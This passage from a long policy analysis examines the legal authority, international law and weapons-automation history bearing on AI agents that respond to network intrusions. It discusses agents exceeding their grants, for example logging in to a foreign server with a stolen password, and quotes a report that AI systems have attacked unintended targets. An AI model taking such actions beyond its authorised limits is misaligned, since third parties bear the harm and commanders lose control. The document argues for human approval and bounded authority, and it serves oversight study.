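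| Leave a decoy file that runs a program on the computer of anyone who steals it | The thief's computer | External |
| Log in to the server with a password found in the malware, just to look | The foreign server | External |
| Flood the server with traffic until it stops answering | The foreign server and the networks around it | External |

An agent trying to contain the intrusion could easily choose to log in, because the password works and logging in would help identify other victims. The decision point should therefore refuse any command that would run on a machine not listed in the army's inventory.

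The network's edge matters so much because the army can't accept the risk of mistakes beyond it. If the agent wrongly isolates a workstation, the army loses two hours of work and its own technician reconnects the machine. If the agent wrongly disables the foreign server, and that server also runs a clinic's appointments, the clinic bears the loss, the army has no right to log in and repair the damage, and the clinic's government may treat the outage as an act of the United States. The cost formula requires an estimate of the harm a mistake would cause, but no American commander can sensibly estimate the harm to the clinic or accept it on the clinic's behalf.

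Joint Publication 3-12 also sorts cyberspace by who controls it. Blue is friendly, red is anything an adversary owns or controls, and grey is everything else. An enemy's presence on a machine doesn't by itself make it red. The foreign server is probably red if the intruder rented it and grey if the intruder broke into an honest customer's server, but the depot's alert would look the same in both cases.

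### Who can approve a response action

Congress has settled that the armed forces may conduct such operations. Under section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the Secretary of Defense conducts operations in cyberspace "when appropriately authorized to do so", including in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. The section covers operations short of hostilities and operations in places where no fighting is under way. It does not authorise any particular operation, so a commander cannot rely on it alone as approval.

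Under other provisions, the approval comes from the President. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a 2012 defence act affirmed that the department may conduct offensive cyber operations "upon direction by the President". A 2022 provision, printed with section 394, lets the President authorise Cyber Command to act in foreign cyberspace after determining that a foreign power is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks against the government or critical infrastructure. One suspicious workstation is not evidence of such a campaign, and an agent can't make the determination, because the statute reserves it for the President.

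The detailed approval process is classified. Cyber operations with significant consequences went to the President for approval under an Obama-era directive until National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) changed the process in 2018. The Congressional Research Service notes only that, according to the department, President Trump delegated additional authorities to the Secretary that year for certain operations. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the change allowed the department and Cyber Command to start operations without first getting White House approval. In a 2020 speech, Paul Ney, then the department's general counsel, said the delegated authorities were well defined and for time-sensitive operations.

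A well-defined delegation for urgent cases might name an adversary, a kind of effect and a limit, much like a row in an authority matrix. But no public document shows how far down the chain of command such authority can go, or that anyone may pass it to software. The State Department had also complained that the military could act without considering diplomacy. PubKGroup reports that agencies in the Biden administration agreed to give the department more say over when to warn a country before entering its networks. Diplomats cannot hold those discussions as quickly as a software agent can send a command.

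*A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (Watford, 2023) explains that an operation's category determines both the authority needed beforehand and the reporting owed afterwards. It argues that the traditional split between military activity and intelligence collection no longer works in cyberspace. An agent makes the split even harder to apply. It might log in to the foreign server to learn who runs it, which looks like intelligence collection, and delete the controlling software five seconds later, which looks like a military operation. A human team would have a reason to stop between the two steps and ask for a different approval, but an agent would need someone to build in that stop.

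### Notice to Congress

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, the Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after any sensitive military cyber operation. Because the notice comes afterwards, it doesn't slow the response. The definition of "sensitive" creates more difficulty for automation. Under the full text in PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations*, the operation must be aimed at a country or a foreign terrorist organisation with which US forces are not in acknowledged hostilities, and must carry a medium or high risk of consequences such as collateral effects, unintended detection or political retaliation. The Secretary can also designate other operations as sensitive.

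The retaliation risk is taken from the political-military assessment in the operation's written plan. An agent that struck back on its own would have no such plan, and so no assessment to show whether the duty applied. It is also unclear whether an operation against an unidentified customer's server counts as "against a country". If the customer later turns out to be a foreign army, the 48 hours may already have passed.

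The duty can apply to defensive operations as well as offensive ones. Since 2019 the statute has listed "a defensive cyber operation" alongside an offensive one, after Congress removed wording that had covered only defensive operations outside the department's networks against an ongoing or imminent threat. The U.S. Code also requires a separate 48-hour notice when the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon and that capability has passed legal review for that purpose. An agent that disabled 40 servers in an hour could therefore leave officials with dozens of legal assessments to make in two days.

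### Private firms and the August 2026 memorandum

In 2026 the US government increased its support for AI agents and for hacking by private companies. Its March cyber strategy pledged to promote agentic AI for "network defense and disruption" (Kraprayoon and Ee, *When AI runs the operations*). A presidential memorandum of 12 August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), then created a programme in which vetted US companies, under government control, may enter or disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups.

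The programme has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. They must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts, and they cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force. A company that finds it has targeted an American or a computer in the United States must stop at once and report it. The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

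These rules do not allow a standing grant. A company might use an agent to carry out an approved operation, since the memorandum doesn't forbid it. But if the agent followed the intruder from the approved server to another one, the company would need separate written approval for the second server. The stop-and-report duty also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and an agent working at machine speed may finish before anyone at the company does.

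Under the memorandum, companies may not target a foreign government, but officials are to assume that a group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This presumption makes it easier to get an operation approved in Washington when a state's involvement is uncertain. Under the international rule on countermeasures, that uncertainty makes the action unlawful. The presumption gives no protection if the group turns out to work for a foreign intelligence service, because another state need not accept it.

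Leonard Bailey, a cybersecurity lawyer, emphasised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* that the memorandum creates no new authorities. Companies therefore depend on the powers federal law enforcement already has. Crowell & Moring (2026) warns that the memorandum does not protect companies from civil claims for collateral damage and exposes them to retaliation. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that by mid-October the government was still finding leaders for the programme and had not decided how to pay or protect companies.

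In US military operations, contractors supply tools but only uniformed personnel may do the hacking, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026). A separate proposal, in a Senate defence bill, would start a trial in which contractors break into foreign systems under Cyber Command's direction but cause no effects there. In Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford compares this to digging a tunnel under a border without sending troops through it, and leaves it to lawyers to decide whether that is an attack. Gary Brown, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, warns that contractors who use their own equipment could become legitimate military targets. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

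In *Fighting AI with AI*, Roberto Baldoni (2026) argues that governments should approve limited defensive steps by agents in advance, such as blocking connections and isolating systems, but that entering an adversary's or a third country's infrastructure needs government authorisation. The depot's matrix makes the same distinction.

### Japan's public rules

Japan has a public statute covering much of what the United States keeps in classified memoranda. Its parliament enacted the Active Cyber Defense Law on 16 May 2025, and the law takes effect in stages, with all of it in force by 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law*. It allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to enter computers used in cyberattacks and neutralise them. *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* explains that the law limits this power to cases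 where officials must act quickly to stop a serious incident or reduce its harm.

Police officers in a new post, the cyber harm prevention officer, do most of this work. The Self-Defense Forces act on the Prime Minister's order when a highly organised attack from abroad requires military skills, and may also protect their own systems and some that US forces in Japan use. If the target appears to be abroad, the officials must consult the foreign minister before acting.

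An independent commission must normally approve the operation beforehand. While the bill was before parliament, Dark Reading reported that an officer could act without approval when time is short, but must then inform the commission, which reviews the action. This exception comes closer than anything else in either country's published law to permitting a fast external response, but it speeds up a person's decision and does not give the power to software. An agent could prepare the file, but the officer would still have to conclude that waiting risked serious harm.

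Officials could come to rely on the exception routinely, since they can describe almost any cyberattack as urgent. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* finds that the law raises serious questions about oversight and international repercussions. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) objects that entering a foreign server when Japan is not under attack could count as a pre-emptive act of war. Japan Press Weekly is close to the Japanese Communist Party, which opposed the law, but the point about foreign servers doesn't depend on the outlet's politics. Even if a Japanese commission makes an operation lawful in Japan, the country that hosts the server may still call it a violation.

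The power to neutralise servers was due to start within 18 months of the law's promulgation, that is, by late November 2026. The police and the Self-Defense Forces do not appear to have announced any use of it by early December, so it is not yet known how often officers will rely on the urgent exception.

### What international law asks about the server

Domestic approval only determines whether an official may act under that country's own law. Whether the action is lawful under international law depends on further facts, and software could establish few of them in seconds.

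| Rule | Fact to establish | Could software establish it in seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Which country the server is in, and what the action will do there | Usually the country; often not the effects |
| Non-intervention | Whether the action coerces another state in its own affairs | Only if it knows everything the server is used for |
| Countermeasures | A state committed a wrong, is responsible for it, and has had any notice due; the response is proportionate | No, though people could establish much of this beforehand |
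| Necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and no other way to avert it | Some signs of peril, but not the absence of alternatives |
| Self-defence | An armed attack by an identified attacker, and a need for force | Perhaps the damage, but not the rest |

**Sovereignty.** States disagree about whether entering a computer in another country is unlawful in itself. Britain has held since 2018 that current law contains no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, so an operation is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on intervention. By contrast, France said in 2019 that it treats a state's cyberattack on French systems as a breach of sovereignty. The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another state's territory as unlawful. The US position is closer to Britain's. Ney argued in his 2020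 speech that state practice doesn't support a general ban on such operations, but he did not claim that they are always lawful.

Because of this disagreement, the same automated command could be acceptable to one host government and unlawful to another. An agent can look up the country where an address is registered, but the server may be in another country, and cloud providers move work between data centres. It would be sensible to design the software to follow the stricter view.

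**Non-intervention.** In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice described coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention, meaning pressure on matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or economic policy. Disabling one rented server to stop malware is unlikely to be coercive. It could be if the server was also counting votes, which the depot's traffic would not show.

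A **countermeasure** is a normally unlawful act that a state may take against another state that has wronged it, to make that state stop. Most governments start from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which require that the wrong happened and that the target state is responsible for it. For the state to be responsible, the attacker must be part of it, or act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The location of the server used in the attack doesn't establish responsibility.

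The injured state must normally call on the other state to stop, and must announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Britain does not accept that a state must always give prior notice, for example when doing so would expose secret capabilities. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, may not use force, and must end once the other state has stopped the wrong and met its obligations.

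Each uncertain fact lowers the chance that the countermeasure is lawful. Suppose the depot's analysts become 95 per cent sure that the attack is real. If it is real, they see a 70 per cent chance that the server's renter is the attacker and not another victim. If the renter is the attacker, they see a 60 per cent chance that a foreign state directs the renter. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 40 per cent. An operator who saw only "95 per cent confidence" would not know this. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures acts at its own peril if it is wrong about the wrongful act, so being honestly 95 per cent sure would not excuse it.

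A government could instead try to justify its response by arguing that the host state knew of the attack from its territory and did nothing. Some states doubt that they have a legal duty to act in that situation. Even if they do, the host must first learn of the attack and have a chance to act, so this argument cannot justify a response within seconds.

**Necessity.** A plea of necessity doesn't require attribution, which makes it attractive for cyber defence. When Japan was preparing its law, officials and advisers pointed to necessity as a possible basis for neutralising a foreign server. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the country it affects. Acting against a server that is about to send a shutdown command to a nation's hospitals might meet the first condition. Acting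 against the depot's server doesn't, because the firewall can block it. When software can choose between internal and external responses, the plea will often fail, because an effective internal response means the external one isn't the only way to protect the interest.

**Self-defence.** Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in response to an armed attack, a term most states reserve for the gravest uses of force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. A workstation sending one encrypted message a minute meets neither standard. Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council immediately.

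Governments have failed to prove who attacked them even in conventional cases. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States had acted in self-defence when it struck Iranian oil platforms after one of its warships hit a mine in the Gulf. Mines in the same area carried serial numbers matching those on other Iranian mines. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim of self-defence. A server address is usually weaker evidence than a serial number, because an attacker can rent or hijack the server.

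### MonsterMind and forged origins

In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. According to the interview, the programme was under development and would look for patterns of foreign attacks in internet traffic and block the attacks automatically. It could also counterattack without human involvement. The NSA declined to discuss the programme, and there is no public evidence that the agency ever deployed the counterattack function.

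Snowden objected that attackers can disguise their location. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Disguising the source takes very little skill in some floods of traffic, because the sender doesn't need a reply and can write a false return address on each packet of data. The depot's workstation, by contrast, exchanges messages with the foreign server, so the server's address is real. But it is still unknown who controls the server, and an attacker who wants to harm a hospital can break into the hospital's machine and attack from there.

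Two automatic systems would be more dangerous than one. Suppose two countries both run software that counterattacks automatically, and a third party launches a single attack on the first that appears to come from the second. The first country's system strikes the second, whose system detects a real attack from the first and strikes back. From then on, both systems identify their attacker correctly, so better attribution wouldn't stop the exchange. A person might stop it by asking why the other country had attacked at all.

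Snowden also objected that the system would violate the Fourth Amendment, because it would have to analyse nearly all private traffic entering the United States to spot attacks in advance. This objection applies to both blocking and retaliation, but only retaliation puts a third party's computer at risk.

### Whether a countermeasure can be automatic

International lawyers disagree about whether a state could ever lawfully automate a countermeasure. Those who believe it could argue that the law regulates what a state does and doesn't prescribe how quickly an official must decide. Officials could establish the facts beforehand. For example, a government might publicly attribute a long campaign to a named state, demand that it stop, announce countermeasures, and approve a list of servers that the campaign uses. Software would then slow any listed server that resumed the attack. People would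 already have made every legal judgement, and the software would control only the timing.

Opponents answer that the facts can change after officials establish them. An intruder may abandon a server and the hosting company may rent it to an ordinary business, making the list wrong within days. The injury may also be smaller than officials expected, which would make the planned response disproportionate. Opponents also argue that the need for speed justifies blocking the attack on the defender's own networks, which requires none of these findings, much more than it justifies punishing the state behind the attack.

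The supporters seem right about the narrow case in their example, which depends on weeks of human work before the software runs and on steps that are temporary and easy to reverse. Software may even be better than people at detecting that an attack has stopped, which is when a countermeasure should usually stop too. But the example does not support letting a system decide within seconds which state to hold responsible for an attack by an unknown attacker.

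### During an armed conflict

War removes some of these obstacles. Once two states are fighting, neither needs a new wrongful act by the other to justify each operation against the other's forces, but attacks must meet the different conditions set by the law of armed conflict.

The attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilian ones. A commercial server becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. The expected civilian harm must still not be excessive compared with that advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce it. Suppose the enemy's hackers rent one virtual machine on a computer that also hosts 300 small businesses. An agent might count the 300 websites in seconds but is far less likely to find out that one of them dispatches ambulances.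 A feasible precaution might be to disable only the hackers' virtual machine, and the attacker would have to cancel the operation if it learned that the hackers had moved.

States disagree about when these rules apply to cyber operations that cause no physical damage. France considers an operation an attack if it stops the target from providing its service, even temporarily. Israel requires physical damage. Disabling a foreign server for a day would therefore be an attack under France's definition but might not be under Israel's. Software operating alongside allies should follow the broader definition, because a coalition would struggle to explain why some of its members thought the rules didn't cover an operation that disabled an ambulance service.

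People can do much of this work in advance by vetting a target list, estimating the civilian harm and giving each entry an expiry date. The depot's cost formula is a poor substitute because it permits action against an improbable threat when delay would do enough harm. An attacker who has real doubt about whether a server is civilian can't resolve that doubt by citing the harm of waiting. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to presume, in case of doubt, that objects normally used for civilian purposes are civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, and the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, doesn't apply here because it excludes cyber capabilities.

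### The Army's plans for offensive agents

The US Army is nevertheless exploring agents that would act inside an adversary's networks, where soldiers have done most of the work until now. Documents that Biddle obtained for The Intercept, published in October 2026, describe a new Army Cyber Command programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. One, which the command circulated to potential contractors, describes agents that could "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and be capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets".

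The documents show what the Army wants to buy, but they are not evidence that agents are already attacking anyone. They also do not make clear whether people or the agent would identify the targets, which is the most important legal point. If the targets are already "identified", people may have chosen them, and an agent that finds its way to an approved machine resembles the narrow case that supporters of automation describe. If the agent also does the "identifying", it would be making the judgement that the principle of distinction requires. David Krueger, a critic of the programme, told Biddle that AI systems have already attacked computers they were not meant to target.

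Even when a target is approved, an agent may reach it by passing through computers whose owners haven't consented. If the approval names only the target, the agent decides whose systems to enter, and so how much risk the United States takes. The matrix would have to list permitted routes as well as permitted targets, and the agent would have to stop when it reached a machine on neither list.

### The depot's foreign server

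Both countries reach the same answer for the last response in the depot's matrix, but in different ways. The comparison assumes that the Japanese depot belongs to the Self-Defense Forces.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who could approve disabling the server | The President, or the Secretary of Defense under delegated authority | A cyber harm prevention officer, or the Prime Minister for a military operation |
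| Check beforehand | A largely classified process | The independent commission, unless there is no time, and the foreign minister |
| Check afterwards | Notice to Congress within 48 hours if the operation is sensitive | Review by the commission if the officer acted without approval |
| Could the agent act alone at 02:40? | No | No |

In the United States, the operations centre has authority only over the logistics network, so neither its commander nor its agent can approve the action. Cyber Command could seek approval if better evidence linked the server to a foreign power. The private-company programme doesn't help either, because the analysts don't know whether a criminal group is involved and the directors would still have to approve the operation in writing.

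In Japan, an officer could lawfully act faster, but this alert wouldn't justify it. The chance of a real attack is 9 per cent, nobody has found serious harm, and blocking the address stops the messages. If the analysts later found the same server directing an attack on hospitals, and the officer couldn't reach the commission, the officer might use the urgent exception, with the agent supplying only the evidence.

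The row in the matrix therefore remains "no grant", but the agent can still save the workstation's traffic records within the limits on interception, look up the hosting company in public registers, and draft a report for Cyber Command. It can also draft a request that the company suspend its customer, which may be the quickest lawful way to get the server switched off. The duty analyst should decide whether to send the request, because hosting companies often forward complaints to the customer, and if the customer is the intruder, the request would reveal that the army has noticed the intrusion.

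## Automated defence that uses physical force

Neither the United States nor Japan would let the depot's agent disable a foreign server by itself. Yet since 1980, US warships have carried a gun that can select a target and fire without human approval. Missiles arrive too fast for people to discuss how to respond, so air defence officers have spent decades deciding in advance what a machine may do alone, and their rules resemble authority matrices. Some failures of those rules killed people on the defenders' own side.

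### Free, tight and hold

Air defence crews work under a weapons control status, which sets what they may fire at. The last column of the table below gives a rough equivalent for the depot's agent.

| Status | What the crew may fire at | Equivalent for isolating computers |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | Isolate any machine that behaves oddly, unless it is on a protected list |
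| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | Isolate only machines with confirmed malware |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Isolate only on an analyst's order |

The settings matter most for an unidentified target, which a crew may shoot down under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Weapons free therefore makes sense only where few friendly aircraft fly. Commanders can set the status separately for aircraft and missiles, and for particular areas and times, so a full set of orders has rows much like those in the depot's matrix.

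Engagement authority is the power to order a weapon to fire at a particular target. The joint force commander holds this authority and normally delegates it to an area air defence commander. That officer can keep decisions about aircraft at headquarters and let individual batteries decide about ballistic missiles, which leave no time to request approval.

Under US Army doctrine, a battery that loses all contact with headquarters keeps the last status and rules it received, and its own commander takes over engagement decisions. The Army's term for this, "autonomous operation", refers to the battery's isolation, not its software. The depot's local decision point would work similarly during jamming, except that its copy of the matrix expires after a day.

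An order to "cease fire" prevents new launches but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also means destroying those missiles if the equipment can do so. The kill switch in the Army's Project Griffin is closer to "cease fire".

### Weapons with an automatic mode

Phalanx is the gun that US warships use as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar finds and tracks a target, its computer assesses whether the target is a threat, and the gun fires. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, less time than people in Yan's study took to judge one request from a personal assistant. The captain's main decision is therefore when to switch on automatic mode.

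Aegis, the combat system on US Navy destroyers, lets crews choose how much to automate, according to former Pentagon official Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Crews write "doctrine statements", which set out how the system should treat tracks with certain features, such as speed, height and direction. In most modes a person must still fire, but in Auto-Special mode the ship fires at any track that matches the statement unless someone stops it. A doctrine statement is close to a standing grant, since an officer writes it beforehand for a defined class of target. Its conditions are also easier to test than an agent's own confidence, because radar can measure them.

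Those conditions are safe only if no friendly object meets them. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released a cloud of radar-reflecting strips to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, in automatic mode, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

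Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies each tracked object and recommends which to engage, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the software engages qualifying targets unless the operator intervenes. These modes correspond to the supervised and conditional levels on Zeltser's scale, respectively. In 2003, each mode led to the loss of a friendly aircraft.

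### The Tornado and the Hornet

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 board of inquiry report describes what the Patriot crew saw. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an unidentified object heading straight at them. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

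The board found several contributing causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were generic, covering types from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery had not loaded one of the sets of codes for challenging aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor view of the wider airspace. They had also trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

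The rules let a crew fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, even under weapons hold. Once the software had labelled the Tornado a missile, the stricter rules for firing at aircraft no longer protected it. A wrong entry in the depot's inventory could remove the login server's protection in the same way.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, which should have kept it from firing. The officer in charge saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system then fired two missiles, although nobody had ordered it to. The crew don't seem to have realised that their last chance to prevent the launch was before the launchers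 became ready.

An operator could make the same mistake with the Navy's protection-level prototype, because raising the level also arms an automatic tool. The screen should therefore list what the software could do on its own at the new level.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of the Patriot missile system. Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the task force was confident that they had destroyed at least eight. Over the same campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

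With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on 1 flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be false. At 1 flight in 1,000, more than four in five would be false. The depot's alerts had the same base-rate problem, but here the errors affect pilots instead of workstations. The actual risk was higher than these figures suggest, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft many times, giving more than one chance of error per flight.

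The task force found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also called for better identification equipment and data sharing between systems. Exercises had exposed the identification problem many times before the war, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

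Later Patriot software was designed to distinguish better between aircraft and different kinds of missile, but the system kept its automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army after the shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at supervising a system that rarely requires intervention. He wanted crews to have much deeper training so that they could tell when the software was likely to be wrong. The reviews therefore give little support to just adding an approval button, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had.

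An earlier disaster supports Hawley's point. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain ordered the launch.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised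 weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each target. A captain who checks that no friendly aircraft are near before switching Phalanx to automatic could meet the standard. The weapon must also finish its engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. This rule would be useful in an authority matrix because it limits where and for how long a grant of authority applies.

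Depending on its intended use, an autonomous weapon may need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

| Intended use | Senior review? |
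|---|---|
| Engages only targets that an operator has selected, and has no autonomous mode | No |
| Defends a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle from time-critical or saturation attacks, under an operator's supervision, by engaging equipment | No |
| Defends deployed uncrewed vehicles, under an operator's supervision, by engaging equipment | No |
| Uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
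| Selects and engages targets by itself in any other way | Yes |

The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, though many people inside and outside the department wrongly believe it bans certain weapons.

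The exemption for local defence covers much of what Phalanx and Patriot do. A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones than people can deal with one at a time. If 50 drones fly at a base from a kilometre away at 20 metres a second, an operator has 50 seconds, or one second for each. The exemption is reasonable in that case, but it depends on effective supervision. An operator may be able to stop Phalanx's second burst but is unlikely to stop its first. Limiting the weapon to equipment targets also doesn't protect people if the software can misidentify a piloted aircraft as a missile, as Patriot's did.

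The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, as the 2012 version did. Without this senior review, the Army can therefore field an agent that isolates computers, and Cyber Command could field one that attacks foreign servers. The directive's standard of human judgement doesn't bind either agent, but the exclusion doesn't give them permission to act. Both remain subject to the other approvals and laws that govern networks.

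The boundary is less clear for counter-drone devices. One that takes over a drone through its control link resembles a cyberspace capability, while one that jams the link with noise is easier to call a non-kinetic weapon. Either could avoid senior review, the first under the cyberspace exclusion and the second under the exemption for non-lethal force against equipment.

### A revision due in September 2026

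On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption of AI while respecting the chain of command. Before the deadline, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (now a secondary name for the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 version as current. No revised or replacement text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. A commander who relies on it should confirm that no unpublished revision applies.

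Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether that had happened. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the existing review.

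Congress may write part of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless "appropriate levels of human judgment" are part of the process. The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules binding. Neither the bill nor the directive defines the human judgement required, and this vagueness is partly deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations argued that the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances.

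### The dispute over definitions

In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for keeping the directive's categories but making them more precise. One complaint is that it isn't clear how narrow a "specific target group" must be. The article infers from the directive's examples that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense had already settled this in the glossary, where neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific group.

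In Just Security's other, harder example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander selected the formation, but software now has to decide which tanks in the area belonged to it. The glossary doesn't make clear whether the drones are still attacking the group the commander selected. Network defenders face a similar problem whenever someone approves action against "the infected machines" and the agent then decides which machines those are.

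The article also points out that some weapons that can work autonomously need a person's approval only because of policy. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but its operators make the final decision to attack. The directive partly covers this, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes doesn't qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. But that depends on whether the department intends to use the autonomous mode, which outsiders can't see. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, makes the related criticism that many existing weapons, such as the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells over bases, fit more than one definition depending on their mode.

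Putting one weapon in several categories seems less of a defect than the Lieber Institute suggests. An authority matrix also gives one agent several levels of authority, and a commander needs to know what a weapon may do in its current mode more than what kind it is.

The more serious objection concerns software that influences the choice of target before any weapon is involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Tornado engagement shows why. It looks semi-autonomous under the directive's definitions because an operator chose to fire. But the decisive error was in the software's classification, and the operator had about a minute and almost no independent evidence with which to catch it.

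### Drones over bases at home

Suppose a small drone hovers over the depot on the night of the network alert. At a base in the United States, the commander may have a working weapon but lack the legal authority to use it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so ordinary ways of stopping one can be crimes. In August 2020, four federal departments and agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Aviation Administration, published an advisory warning buyers of counter-drone equipment about these laws.

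| Response to the drone | Law it might otherwise break |
|---|---|
| Intercept its control signal to find the operator | Wiretap Act and other surveillance statutes |
| Jam the signal | Communications law, which forbids interference with authorised radio signals |
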